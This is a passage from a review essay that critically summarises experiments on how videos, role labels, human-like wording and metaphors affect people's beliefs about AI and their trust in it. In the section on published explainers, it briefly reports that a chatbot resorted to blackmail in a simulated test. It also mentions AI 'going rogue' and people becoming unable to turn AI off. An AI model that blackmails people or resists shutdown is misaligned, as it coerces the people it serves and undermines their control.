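| Heart | 2.48 | 2.40 | 2.58 | 3.05 |
| Mind | 4.58 | 4.54 | 4.55 | 5.05 |

In this version, the companion video raised ratings in every category, including body. The two papers disagree because the older scheme counts "having intentions" and "having thoughts" as body items, along with "getting hungry". For the 2026 paper, the researchers used factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, and this moved intentions and thoughts to the emotional category. The new grouping is more sensible, but the researchers adopted it after seeing the data. As with neighborhood watches in the crime experiments, part of the conclusion depends on how the researchers sorted the answers.

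The table also contains a null result that bears on explanations of mechanism. People who had just learned that a language model works by predicting the next word attributed about as much mental capacity to it as people who had watched nothing. One possible reason is that the machine video borrows mental vocabulary. The narrator says that attention helps the model "pay attention" to context clues and invites viewers to notice themselves doing the same. (Other experiments, which come next, test such wording on its own.)

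Some of the companion effect may come from viewers repeating what the video said rather than reporting what they believe. The researchers told viewers to rate language models based on their prior experience "and what you just learned in the video". Someone who had just heard that models understand people might therefore give a high rating to "understanding how others are feeling" without believing it. To test this, the researchers set aside five capacities that the companion video mentions. On the other 35, the companion group still gave higher ratings than the group that saw no video (3.05 against 2.66, p < 0.001), so viewers did draw some inferences of their own.

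On the five capacities from the video, however, the gap was 0.99 (5.12 against 4.13), about two and a half times as large. The list of five also omits "feeling love" and "having desires", although the narrator describes a friend who cares about the user and wants to know them better. The share of the effect that went beyond the video's claims is probably smaller than the test suggests.

### More confidence after any video

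After the 40 ratings, participants said how confident they were in their answers. Confidence averaged 4.95 out of 7 among those who had watched a video and 4.47 among those who hadn't (p < 0.001), although the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly (2.51 against 2.44). Chen and colleagues infer that any information about language models, whatever its content, can make people more confident in their beliefs.

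The researchers pooled the three video groups and compared them with the group that watched nothing, which doesn't establish that each video raised confidence. Viewers also wrote down something they had learned and spent a median of 14 minutes on the study, against 6.5 for the others. A video on an unrelated subject would have shown whether the content mattered or only the effort. If confidence rose in all three groups, it can't reflect better knowledge in all of them, because the companion and machine groups gave different answers about the same systems.

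People who watched the machine video were more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15, against 4.70 without a video) and felt more positive about language models (4.98 against 4.48). The tool video raised confidence further, to 5.39, but unlike the machine video it gives advice on how to use the models. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the machine video's two effects are each about 0.4 standard deviations. That is well above the average of 0.11 that Brugman and colleagues found for political metaphors, though those experiments usually used a short text.

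The result for positive feeling is less certain than the one for confidence in using the models. Chen and colleagues asked five questions of this kind, so a strict correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01. The confidence result meets that standard (p < 0.001), but the result for positive feeling does not (p = 0.030). None of the videos changed people's confidence that they could learn to program a language model.

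It is unknown whether the machine group's extra confidence was justified. Only that group answered four questions about the mechanism, such as how a model usually selects the next word, so its understanding cannot be compared with that of the other groups. No one tested whether the machine group could get better results from a language model. The experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, discussed later, directly examine the difference between feeling that one understands something and understanding it.

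A popular account of interpretability research, like the machine video, gives laypeople a few minutes of explanation about what happens inside a model. If it has the same effect, readers will feel more capable and more favorable toward the technology, but will be no less inclined to see a mind in it.

People who had watched the companion video attributed the most mental capacity to language models but trusted their results least. Their trust ratings averaged 4.31, compared with 4.77 for people who had watched the tool video, and the other two groups fell in between. Writers therefore can't assume that a more human-like portrayal makes people more trusting.

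### Whether viewers followed a chatbot's answers

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to new participants (604 after exclusions) who used language models no more than once or twice a week. Participants rated only ten capacities, and the researchers varied whether they did so before or after a task that measured reliance. The companion video again raised the ratings, and the effects of the videos did not differ significantly from those nine months earlier (p = 0.176).

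The average rating of the five cognitive capacities included in both studies fell from 5.58 in 2024 to 5.22 in 2025. The researchers suggest this happened because people had become more familiar with the technology. But they selected the 2024 sample by self-rated knowledge and the 2025 sample by how often people used language models, which alone may explain the difference.

Participants answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Before choosing, they read a response of about 100 words from "Theta", a fictitious AI system. The researchers wrote the responses in advance with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the responses were correct, and half of both the correct and the incorrect responses contradicted themselves. For example, one correct response began by saying that diving at Port Royal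 was possible and later said that the Jamaican government had completely banned it. The researchers told GPT-4o to place each contradiction where a careful reader would notice it but someone skimming would not.

Reliance meant giving the same answer as Theta. The videos made no significant difference to it overall (p = 0.487):

| Video | Answers that agreed with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
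| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

Contradictions affected agreement much more than the videos did. Participants agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the self-contradictory ones. The machine group agreed with only 57% of the contradictory responses, so the other three groups averaged about 64%. The machine group also agreed with 87% of the consistent responses, slightly above the overall average, so its members distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of response and were not more suspicious in general. The interaction between video and consistency was significant (p = 0.012) and part of the planned analysis, but it comes from a single sample.

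Chen and colleagues suggest that presenting language models as machines could help people stay vigilant. Vigilance did not improve accuracy in this task because contradictory responses were correct as often as consistent ones. Across all groups, participants answered about 45% of the questions correctly whether or not Theta had contradicted itself, which is worse than guessing. They agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), perhaps because their own hunches were also wrong. The machine group's caution would be more useful outside the experiment, where a contradiction is usually a sign of error.

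### Why beliefs moved and behavior mostly did not

People's beliefs about an AI system's mind may have only a small influence on whether they accept its answers to trivia questions. In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues found that people who rated the cognitive capacities of language models one point higher had about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta. Ratings of emotional capacities did not predict agreement.

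In the 2024 study, the companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. If the correlation between these ratings and agreement were causal, that increase would raise agreement from about 76% to about 77%. The study was too small to reliably detect such a change. With about 150 people per group and eight answers each, two groups would have to differ by about five percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every answer counted as independent. The null result for reliance is therefore compatible with beliefs having a small effect on behavior.

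The task also gave participants better evidence than the video did. They could read Theta's response, and a contradiction in it changed agreement by 23 points. Using Theta seems to have weakened the videos' message. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated language models after the task gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated them before it (5.41 against 5.83, p = 0.042). The tool group showed a similar drop, but the difference across all the videos was not significant, so the evidence for this effect is weak.

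There may also have been opposing influences. In the 2024 study, companion viewers attributed more knowledge and intelligence to language models than tool viewers did, but trusted their output less. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may enjoy talking to it without consulting it on factual questions, such as the water content of the lungs. Finally, the video had more or less supplied the answers to the rating questions, so participants could repeat its message more easily there than in the task.

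Chen and colleagues list several limits to these findings. They measured the effect of one video immediately after people watched it, whereas people outside the laboratory meet many conflicting messages over months. Half of Theta's responses were wrong and half contradictory, which is more than users normally encounter. The questions were trivia with nothing at stake, and the researchers say that the results might differ for medical advice or emotional support. The companion video promotes chatbots for emotional support, so a task that measured confiding in a chatbot would have been a more sensitive test of that video.

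### Teammate, support or tool

A few words can also give an AI system a role without explaining anything about it. In *What's in a Name?* (*Human Factors*, 2026), Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson studied the roles of teammate, support and tool. They measured mind perception on two scales, one for agency, such as strategic thinking and setting goals, and one for conscious experience, such as emotions and sensations.

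In an initial survey of 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week, those who regarded their AI system as a teammate attributed more agency and experience to it. The survey didn't randomly assign these views, so it can't show whether regarding AI as a teammate leads people to attribute these qualities to it or the reverse.

The researchers then ran two experiments in which university students read about a newcomer joining their team and gave their impressions. In one, with 485 students, the newcomer was either a person or an AI system, and the text introduced it as either a "teammate" or a "support". Students rated the AI system's agency at 4.68 on a seven-point scale when it was called a "teammate" and 4.35 when it was called a "support" (p = 0.062). Ratings of experience hardly differed. The label made no difference to how much mind students saw in a human newcomer,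 presumably because they already assumed that people have minds.

In an experiment with 505 students, Harris-Watson and colleagues compared "teammate" with "tool", the two labels that companies and researchers usually debate. Students rated the AI system higher on both agency and experience when it was called a "teammate". They also rated how useful and easy to work with it seemed, and whether they wanted to work with it. The researchers split the label's effect on these three judgments into the part explained by perceived agency and experience and the remainder. The part explained by agency was positive but small, at about 0.1 points for each judgment. The remainder was negative, at −0.27 for usefulness, −0.42 for ease and −0.35 for the wish to work with it.

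Harris-Watson and colleagues conclude that the label "teammate" may have hidden drawbacks, perhaps because it makes people worry about their jobs. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect on mind perception. They randomized the label, but not how much mind each student perceived in the AI. Students who see more agency in an AI system may also like AI more in general, so an analysis that holds perceived agency constant can show a negative effect of the label even if the label puts nobody off. The simple comparison between "teammate" and "tool" avoids this problem, and it showed no significant difference on two of the three judgments. The researchers also note that the negative effect did not appear consistently across their studies.

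They also excluded many more people than Chen and colleagues did. They dropped 45% of 876 students and 47% of 950 for failing attention or comprehension checks or being otherwise inattentive, compared with 4% and 1% in the two video studies. Exclusions this large may make the groups no longer comparable.

### Whether the labels and the videos do the same thing

Both research teams found that the more human-like description increased mind perception, but they manipulated different things. One team used a role label, which places an AI system within a group and leaves people to infer what kind of thing it is. The other team's companion video made direct claims about empathy and understanding. The label also applied to an imaginary system in an imaginary workplace, while the videos were about products that participants could name and had often tried.

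Even similar words have different meanings in the two studies. A teammate is someone who shares the work, while a companion is someone who cares. In the label experiments, a "tool" is a less collaborative newcomer, but the tool video taught people how to use a language model and raised their confidence that they could. The label experiments have no equivalent of the machine video, since no role label explains how a system works. Neither study's results can therefore count as a replication of the other's.

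Mind perception combines ideas that may have separate effects. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested two of them separately by describing AI systems as autonomous (able to act independently) or sentient (able to feel). Averaged over their experiments, sentience changed people's reactions more than autonomy did. This may help explain why the companion video, which is mostly about feeling, clearly raised mind perception, while replacing "support" with "teammate" barely did. But the video and the wording change also differ in length and detail, which would explain the results just as well.

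There is some evidence that a label alone can change what people do. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, posted by the International Society for Presence Research (ISPR) in 2026, describes a study by Emma Wiles, a business professor at Boston University, in which managers caught 18% fewer errors when told that the work came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. This result and the video study's null result for reliance would both make sense if descriptions of AI mainly influence how carefully people check its work, which a simple count of agreements would largely miss. The machine video also affected behavior only where there was a fault to notice, in Theta's contradictory responses.

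## Human-like wording against mechanical wording in descriptions of AI

The companion video told viewers that a language model is like a caring friend, but everyday writing compares AI to people more subtly. A journalist may write that a chatbot "thinks" before it answers, or that an algorithm "decides" what people see, without meaning to make a claim about the system's mind. Such anthropomorphic wording attributes human traits to an AI system, while mechanical wording describes the same events as processing, calculating or producing output. Critics want writers to switch to mechanical wording, and several research teams have tested whether the switch changes what readers think.

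### The case against human-like words

In 2022 Emily Tucker, executive director of the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, announced plans to stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". She worried that the public would assume the technology is more capable than it is. Francis Hunger, who proposed replacement terms in 2023, argued that anthropomorphic language feeds hype and hides the harm AI does.

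*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) collects further objections to human-like wording from the academic literature. People who trust a system too much may rely on it for a diagnosis or an investment. People who admire its skill with data may assume that it is just as good at ethical judgment. And if a system seems to act on its own, it becomes harder to say who is to blame when the system causes harm.

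These arguments infer what readers will believe from what a word means, but people often use human-like words without believing what they imply. Someone who says that a car "refuses" to start doesn't think it has a will. Inie and colleagues found few experiments on whether human-like wording changes what readers believe. Two years later, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, still called the assumption behind the criticism largely unexamined.

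### Sixteen imaginary products

Inie and colleagues invented 16 AI products and arranged them in eight pairs. One pair was a restaurant recommender and a stock-picking app, and another was a self-driving truck and a driverless sleeper bus. They wrote two descriptions of each product, both under 80 words. In the human-like version, the restaurant app "understands your dining preferences" and remembers past ratings. In the mechanical version, it creates a model of the user's inclinations and stores the ratings.

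Every participant saw all eight pairs of products. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, was described in human-like words and the other in mechanical words. Participants then chose the product they would be more likely to trust as a user (personal trust), or the one they thought would give better output for its users (general trust). In the first study, 333 people answered both questions. In the second, 307 people answered only the personal trust question and 314 only the general trust question, for a total of 954 participants across both studies.

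If wording made no difference, people would choose the human-like version half the time. They chose it in 2,544 of 4,985 personal-trust choices (51.0%, p = 0.14) and 2,529 of 4,968 general-trust choices (50.9%, p = 0.20). A 51% share means that people chose a product about two percentage points more often when its description was human-like rather than mechanical. This difference is about the same size as the effect of metaphorical wording in Brugman and colleagues' meta-analysis of political messages. The 95% confidence interval for the personal-trust share is 49.6% to 52.4%, so the true gap could be anywhere from about one point in favor of mechanical wording to about five in favor of human-like wording.

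One member of the team, the linguist Emily Bender, has long argued publicly for more accurate descriptions of AI, so the researchers had no obvious motive to find human-like words harmless.

The researchers analyzed each person's eight choices as if eight different people had made them. This does little harm to the overall test, because if wording matters to nobody, a separate random draw for each pair decides whether the preferred product carries the human-like text. But the pooled figures cannot show whether people respond differently to the wording. A share near 50% would also appear if some participants consistently preferred human-like wording and as many consistently avoided it. The researchers could have checked this by counting how often each person chose the human-like text.

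Treating choices as independent is riskier when comparing groups of people. Inie and colleagues compared people by gender, age, education, socio-economic status and computer knowledge, and found that only age was associated with a preference for one wording, and only for personal trust. The preference for human-like descriptions was strongest among the 26 people aged 61 to 65. A few people with strong preferences, each counted eight times, could account for much of that result, and the researchers decline to generalize from it.

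The products mattered much more than the wording. In the first study, 81% of participants trusted a meal-planning app more than an app that restocks socks and underwear. Participants' comments show that many picked the product that could do less damage if it failed, preferring a restaurant app to one that handles money, or a truck full of goods to a bus full of people. Some distrusted both products and chose the one they distrusted less. The forced choice therefore measured relative trust, and a few verbs could do little to change which product people chose.

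### Neurons, synapses and "weighted networks"

The researchers sorted human-like wording into four types and used one type for each pair of products. In the second study, they gave each pair a different type. The table shows how often people chose the human-like version when asked about personal trust.

| Type of wording | Examples | First study | Second study | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | "understands", "remembers" | 56.5% | 49.8% | 53.3% |
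| Acting | "monitors", "chooses" | 47.3% | 55.0% | 51.1% |
| Biological metaphor | "neurons", "synapses" | 47.6% | 49.2% | 48.4% |
| Communicating | "talk", "tell" | 51.6% | 51.1% | 51.4% |

Only two of the eight results from the separate studies are significant, the one for thinking words in the first study (p < 0.001) and the one for acting words in the second (p = 0.015). Both come from the same four products, two recommenders and two personal assistants, which the researchers described with thinking words in the first study and acting words in the second. When they used thinking words for tutoring and shopping apps instead, the advantage of those words disappeared. People may have liked livelier descriptions of these four products, whether the verbs were about thinking or acting.

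Biological metaphors had no significant effect in either study. One text described "Judy", a system that advises juries. In the human-like version, past trials are fed to its "brain", whose "digital neurons" digest the data. In the mechanical version, the trials go into a CPU, where algorithms process them. The mechanical texts also replaced "neural networks" with "weighted networks". Across both studies, people chose the product with the biological description in 601 of 1,243 choices. The confidence interval for the effect of a biological description runs from a decrease of about nine percentage points in how often people chose a product to an increase of about two.

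Inie and colleagues suspect that biological wording may seem contrived and put people off, but their evidence is weak. Of the participants who chose Judy, 89 had seen the mechanical text and 60 the biological one. Of those who chose its rival, JurisDecide, 78 had seen the mechanical text and 88 the biological one. The researchers admit that their suspicion cannot explain the JurisDecide result.

Unequal group sizes may be a simpler explanation. The 177 people who chose either the mechanical Judy or the biological JurisDecide had all seen those two texts side by side, while only 138 people saw the opposite combination. The texts shown to more people would be chosen more often even if nobody cared about the wording. The second study had the same imbalance for a pair of surveillance drones, with 165 people in one arrangement and 140 in the other.

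Some participants misunderstood the mechanical texts. One person chose a mechanically described product because "this one doesn't use neural networks so it's most likely to be more accurate", although the text described the same technology under a less familiar name. Another trusted an email assistant "more than any AI" because the text called it "automatic pattern matching". This complicates Tucker's proposal, because readers who know a technology by its metaphorical name may not realize it is involved when a writer drops that name. It also matters for any literal control text about neural networks, since many readers now take "neural" as a plain label.

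### Published explainers, edited line by line

Product pitches are short, and people have little reason to care about imaginary apps. Hou and colleagues gave participants seven or eight pages of real writing about AI and asked for their views before and after reading. They recruited 900 Americans without a computing background on Prolific between January and May 2026, and analyzed the answers of the 815 who got at least seven of nine reading questions right.

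One packet combined an explainer on language models by the internet company Cloudflare, a feature from MIT Technology Review and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model. Another covered recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The researchers edited each packet into a human-like and a mechanical version, which differed in two ways. The mechanical version replaced verbs that people associate with humans, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. It also presented the system as a tool people use rather than something that acts. For example, a recommender described as a smart engine that makes predictions became a set of algorithms that companies use to make predictions.

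A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including an account of a chatbot that resorted to blackmail in a simulated test. The purpose was to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. If it couldn't, a null result for wording would mean little. (The effect of risk framing on support for AI development belongs to the section on policy judgments.)

The questions gave thirteen outcomes, which the table lists. For each one, the researchers compared the average change from before to after reading between readers of human-like packets and readers of mechanical ones. After reading, those given the human-like language-model packet rated AI's effect on society at 2.33, and those given the mechanical one rated it at 1.97. The same gap existed before reading (2.20 against 1.84), so it was not an effect of the wording. Both groups became more positive by 0.13.

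The researchers report Bayes factors and treat values above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong evidence, and between one-third and 3 as inconclusive.

| Outcome | Bayes factor for no difference between wordings, both technologies pooled | Bayes factor for a change after the danger text |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.67 | 0.21 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 6.36 | 0.31 |
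| Responsibility of the AI system | 7.32 | 0.45 |
| Loss of human control | 7.14 | 0.68 |
| AI as good as doctors in 10–20 years | 4.93 | 0.45 |
| Preference for AI over doctors | 6.19 | 0.80 |
| AI as good as teachers in 10–20 years | 1.78 | 0.55 |
| Preference for AI over teachers | 5.87 | 0.71 |
| Replacement of human experts | 4.90 | 2.60 |
| Replacement of human interaction | 3.82 | 0.51 |
| The six preceding items combined | 9.17 | 0.14 |
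| Effectiveness of safety testing | 7.96 | 36.87 |
| Overall effect on society | 8.21 | 147,324 |

With both technologies pooled, the evidence favored no effect of wording on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the thirteenth. The three results on responsibility are evidence against the worry that human-like words shift blame from companies to machines. The mechanical packet on recommendation systems repeatedly named companies as the actors, yet its readers didn't assign developers detectably more responsibility.

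The danger text, by contrast, clearly lowered readers' ratings of AI's effect on society, from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing, from 2.17 to 1.85.

The researchers compared the hypothesis of no effect with a hypothesis of fairly large effects, a comparison that easily favors no effect. For five-point questions, they assumed effects spread around zero with a standard deviation of half a point. The average size of an effect, in either direction, would then be about 0.4 points, as much as several pages of warnings changed opinions about society.

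Hou and colleagues also repeated the analysis for each technology separately, assuming smaller effects. When they halved the expected effect size, the number of outcomes that favored no effect dropped from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. They call the conclusions generally consistent across these settings, which is true in that no comparison gave even moderate evidence for an effect of wording, but the evidence against a small effect is weak. Based on the published figures, the pooled effect of human-like wording on views of AI's effect on society was about 0.03 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so an effect up to a third as large as the danger text's is still possible.

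The human-like version of the MIT Technology Review feature states that nobody fully understands how the models think and make their decisions, while the mechanical version states that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Both groups read that the models are opaque and that researchers study them like strange phenomena of nature, which is close to the organism metaphor for interpretability. Because both groups read this message, the experiment can show the effect of adding verbs such as "think" to it, but not how readers respond to the message.

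Elsewhere the versions differ in more than verbs. The human-like text mentions a team trying to stop a hypothetical superintelligence "from going rogue", while in the mechanical text the team seeks predictable and reliable outcomes. The mechanical version therefore removes a frightening idea as well as the anthropomorphic wording. This would have been a serious flaw if the groups had ended up with different fears about losing control of AI. They did not, and the null result is a little more persuasive because the content also differed.

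The mechanical text may also have been harder to follow. After exclusions, 162 of 200 people remained in the mechanical language-model group and 175 of 200 in the human-like group. Chance could explain the difference (p ≈ 0.07), but so could careless readers losing attention when the prose is duller.

To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about responsibility, loss of control and safety testing before and after the reading. Agreement that humans may lose control fell in all five groups, probably because the later questions were more extreme. One of them asked whether people might become unable to turn advanced AI off. This weakness in the questionnaire affects the results for the danger text more than the wording comparison.

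Agreement fell by 0.14 among readers of the danger text and by an average of about 0.54 in the other four groups. The researchers looked only at the fall within the danger group and called the result inconclusive. The comparison with the other groups suggests that the text made its readers more worried about control, though the published figures are too limited to test this. The results also suggest that subject matter has more effect than style, since agreement fell about twice as far among people who read about recommendation systems as among those who read about language models.

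Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a language model counted the anthropomorphic phrases in their descriptions. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that people used more such phrases after the danger text, but the Bayes factor was 2.671, which is inconclusive by the thresholds in their appendix. For the language-model packets, a Bayes factor of about 18 favored no difference between the human-like and mechanical wordings in how many such phrases readers used. The result for recommendation systems was inconclusive.

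### A precise chatbot and a warm one

Mechanical wording seems to have increased trust in a German experiment. For *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) preregistered two experiments, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. In August 2025, 862 adults from an online panel read a news article about a study in which a chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors. The article stressed either progress and benefits or risk and uncertainty. Within each version, it described the chatbot in human-like terms (empathy and warmth), machine-like terms (precision and objectivity), or neither.

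Participants then rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale. The table gives the estimated differences in trust compared with the risk article that had neither description, for a reader with average experience of AI.

| Article | Neither description | Human-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

In the risk article, machine-like wording raised trust by about half a point (p < 0.001). It also made people rate the system as more useful and more willing to use it. In the progress article, it made no difference to trust. The researchers had instead predicted that wording would matter most when the article was positive. They suggest that only readers of the risk article needed reassurance, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the data.

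In the risk article, human-like wording also raised trust, but by less than machine-like wording, and the effect was not statistically significant after correction for testing four outcomes. The gap between human-like and machine-like wording was 0.20 in the risk article and 0.12 in the progress article. The two wording estimates for the risk article each have a margin of error of about 0.25, so gaps of this size could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence that calling a chatbot precise is better for trust than saying nothing about its manner, at least in a worrying article, but weak evidence that "precise" works better than "warm".

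In Silva Luna and colleagues' second experiment, 868 people read a framed article about AI and labor shortages, then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Half used "Kai", which had a human portrait and a warm style, and half used "InfoBot", which had a chip icon and gave terse, factual answers. Kai produced a much stronger sense of personal connection (0.54 points), but there was no detectable difference in trust, credibility, usefulness or willingness to use the system. Because the chatbots differed in name, picture and style at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of wording. The result resembles that of the 2024 video study, in which the companion video raised ratings of a model's mind without raising trust in its results.

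The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions, which would have removed about three-quarters of the participants. Before analyzing any data, they relaxed the rule to five blocks. This was sensible, but it left many people in the sample who may have clicked through parts of the questionnaire, which would make effects harder to detect.

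### Why the results differ

The German article experiment looks like an exception because its control group was different. Inie and colleagues and Hou and colleagues mostly kept the claims about a system the same and changed the wording. Silva Luna and colleagues compared an article that praises a chatbot's precision with one that doesn't mention it. "Precise" and "objective" are machine-like words, but they are also compliments, and they gave readers information that the control article left out. When the same team compared two flattering descriptions, one warm and one precise, the difference was small and uncertain.

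*The Impact of Labeling Automotive AI as Trustworthy or Reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025), a study of AI in cars, fits this reading. It compared "trustworthy", a word people usually apply to other people, with "reliable", which they usually apply to machines, though both words imply that the system will do its job. Hou and colleagues cite it, along with the product study, as evidence that such wording did not change judgments of AI products overall, though the effect may depend on the technology, the words and the question.

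If people are responding to praise, that would also explain some of the exceptions among the imaginary products. In the first study, people preferred the human-like versions of the restaurant app and the stock-picking app, and the stock-picking app was called an "intelligent" broker in one text and an "automated" broker in the other. But the same substitution made no difference for two tutoring apps in the second study, where people chose the "intelligent" versions only 47% of the time. Testing the idea directly requires an experiment that varies whether a text praises a system separately from whether it uses human or mechanical terms.

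The studies also measured different outcomes. Silva Luna and colleagues asked about trust after an article on a particular chatbot, and Inie and colleagues asked which of two products people trusted more. Hou and colleagues asked about doctors, teachers, blame and society, but did not measure trust in a system. An article can plausibly change what people think of the system it describes without changing their wider views of AI, much as political metaphors change beliefs more than policy preferences.

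None of these experiments tests the critics' strongest claim, about how years of reading about machines that "learn" and "understand" affect public opinion. By 2026, almost nine in ten participants in the study by Hou and colleagues had used a chatbot, and all had presumably seen such words many times. Reading a more careful text for half an hour may not be enough to undo the effect of that exposure, and reading a more colorful one may add almost nothing to it. In that case, the experiments would find no difference whether or not the critics are right about the long-term effect. Even the mechanical packets kept "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", the terms Tucker objects to, so results from them could not show what would happen if writers stopped using those terms.

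## Metaphors given to people before they use an AI system

In most of the experiments so far, people judged AI after reading or watching something, without using the system it described. Outside the laboratory, people often hear a description before they try the system, and their experience can then support or contradict it. They also bring their own comparisons.

### What Americans compare AI to

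Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected metaphors for AI between May 2023 and August 2024. In each of 12 months, they recruited about 1,000 Americans through Prolific and asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" They discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's and analyzed 11,790.

Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20. In the largest groups, people compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 57 people (0.5%) compared it to a thief. No metaphor dominates, so a writer who introduces a new one doesn't have to displace a settled one.

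Cheng and colleagues used the wording of each metaphor to estimate how human-like, warm and competent people found AI, rather than asking them directly. For human-likeness, a language model calculated whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For warmth and competence, software measured how close the answer was in meaning to lists of words that people associate with each quality or its opposite. Human-likeness rose by 34% over the period and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine.

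The direction of these changes is more credible than their size. The warmth score runs from −1 to 1, and a percentage increase on such a scale depends on where zero is set. The software also scores some individual answers oddly, rating "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Such errors matter less in monthly averages, provided they stay about the same from month to month.

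Participants also answered questions about how much they trusted AI. In a statistical model, their demographics, their use of AI and the date of the survey accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding their metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

This does not show that the metaphors cause the trust. An illustrator who believes that AI companies copied her work may both distrust AI and call it a thief for that reason. Someone may call a chatbot an assistant because they already trust it. People also gave their metaphor before answering the other questions, and may have kept their later answers consistent with it. Human-likeness and trust didn't go together in every group. Women and non-binary people used more human-like metaphors than men but trusted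 AI less, while older people used more human-like metaphors than younger people and trusted it more.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish causes, but they advise designers to be careful with figurative language and suggest that "tool" may describe AI more accurately than "genie" or "god". The advice may be good, but showing that a different metaphor would change people's trust requires an experiment that assigns metaphors at random.

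### A toddler, a teenager and a travel executive

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) ran such an experiment for *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants from Mechanical Turk planned a trip from Montreal, choosing a hotel and two flights with what they believed was a chatbot. One of five customer-support workers actually typed the replies, using a fixed database of hotels and flights and without knowing which description of the chatbot the participant had read. Using people kept the quality of the service high and roughly equal across the groups. The researchers excluded 13 participants who suspected a person was replying.

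Each one-sentence description said that the bot was "modeled after" a certain kind of person. To choose the descriptions, the researchers had 50 other people rate each candidate from 1 to 5 for warmth and competence. They rated a "trained professional travel assistant" as warm (3.62) and competent, and a "shrewd travel executive" as competent (3.40) but cold (2.22). They rated a "toddler" as warm (3.36) but incompetent, and an "inexperienced teenager" as neither warm (2.65) nor competent. A fifth group read no metaphor.

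The first study had 140 participants. In a later study, 80 new people said how likely they were to try the system, but they did not get to use it. The table combines the two studies and shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Low-competence metaphor | High-competence metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to try it (no use) | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
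| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it, after use | 4.25 | 3.42 |

A high-competence metaphor attracted people but left them less satisfied after use than a low-competence one did. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to disappointment, saying that users forgive mistakes less readily when they expect competence. Their ratings don't support this explanation, because the system exceeded expectations in both groups. People who read a high-competence metaphor rated usability 0.48 points higher after use than before, while those who read a low-competence metaphor rated it 1.61 points higher. Pleasant surprise in the low-competence group explains the difference in satisfaction at least as well as disappointment in the high-competence group.

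People who read a warm metaphor expected the system to be warmer (3.53 against 2.71). After use, the two groups' warmth ratings did not differ significantly (3.64 against 3.50), but people who had read a warm metaphor were still more willing to cooperate with the system (4.23 against 3.85). They also wrote more and stayed about four minutes longer. The researchers found no other difference in the language of the conversations.

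A second study, with 20 people per group, tested five warm metaphors of increasing competence: toddler, middle schooler, young student, recent graduate and trained professional. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the intention to adopt the system falls steadily as the expected competence rises. But the only significant differences were between the toddler (4.42) and the young student (3.55), recent graduate (3.45) and trained professional (3.35). Willingness to cooperate was also highest for the toddler (4.50), but it was lower for the middle schooler (3.52) than for any of the three more competent figures. The results may reflect the appeal of the toddler metaphor for a hotel-booking system more than a general effect of competence.

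The studies were also small. The researchers calculated that 125 people would be enough to detect an effect they called small (f = 0.05, where f is the spread of the group averages relative to the spread of individual answers), but detecting an effect of that size would take nearly 5,000. With 125, the study could reliably detect only effects about six times as large, so the published differences may well be overestimates. The study of willingness to try the system has reporting errors, including a test statistic that does not match its p-value, but the gap between 1.50 and 2.95 is too large for these to matter much.

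Of the three studies, that one is closest to the situation of someone who reads about a "microscope" or "MRI" for AI. These readers will almost never use the tool itself, so their own experience can't correct the expectations they got from the metaphor.

### A chatbot that supposedly cares

People can also be given a description of a system's intentions. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a mental health support chatbot in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the researchers randomly assigned 310 people to read that the chatbot had no motives, that it cared about their well-being, or that it would try to deceive them. Everyone then talked to it for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend.

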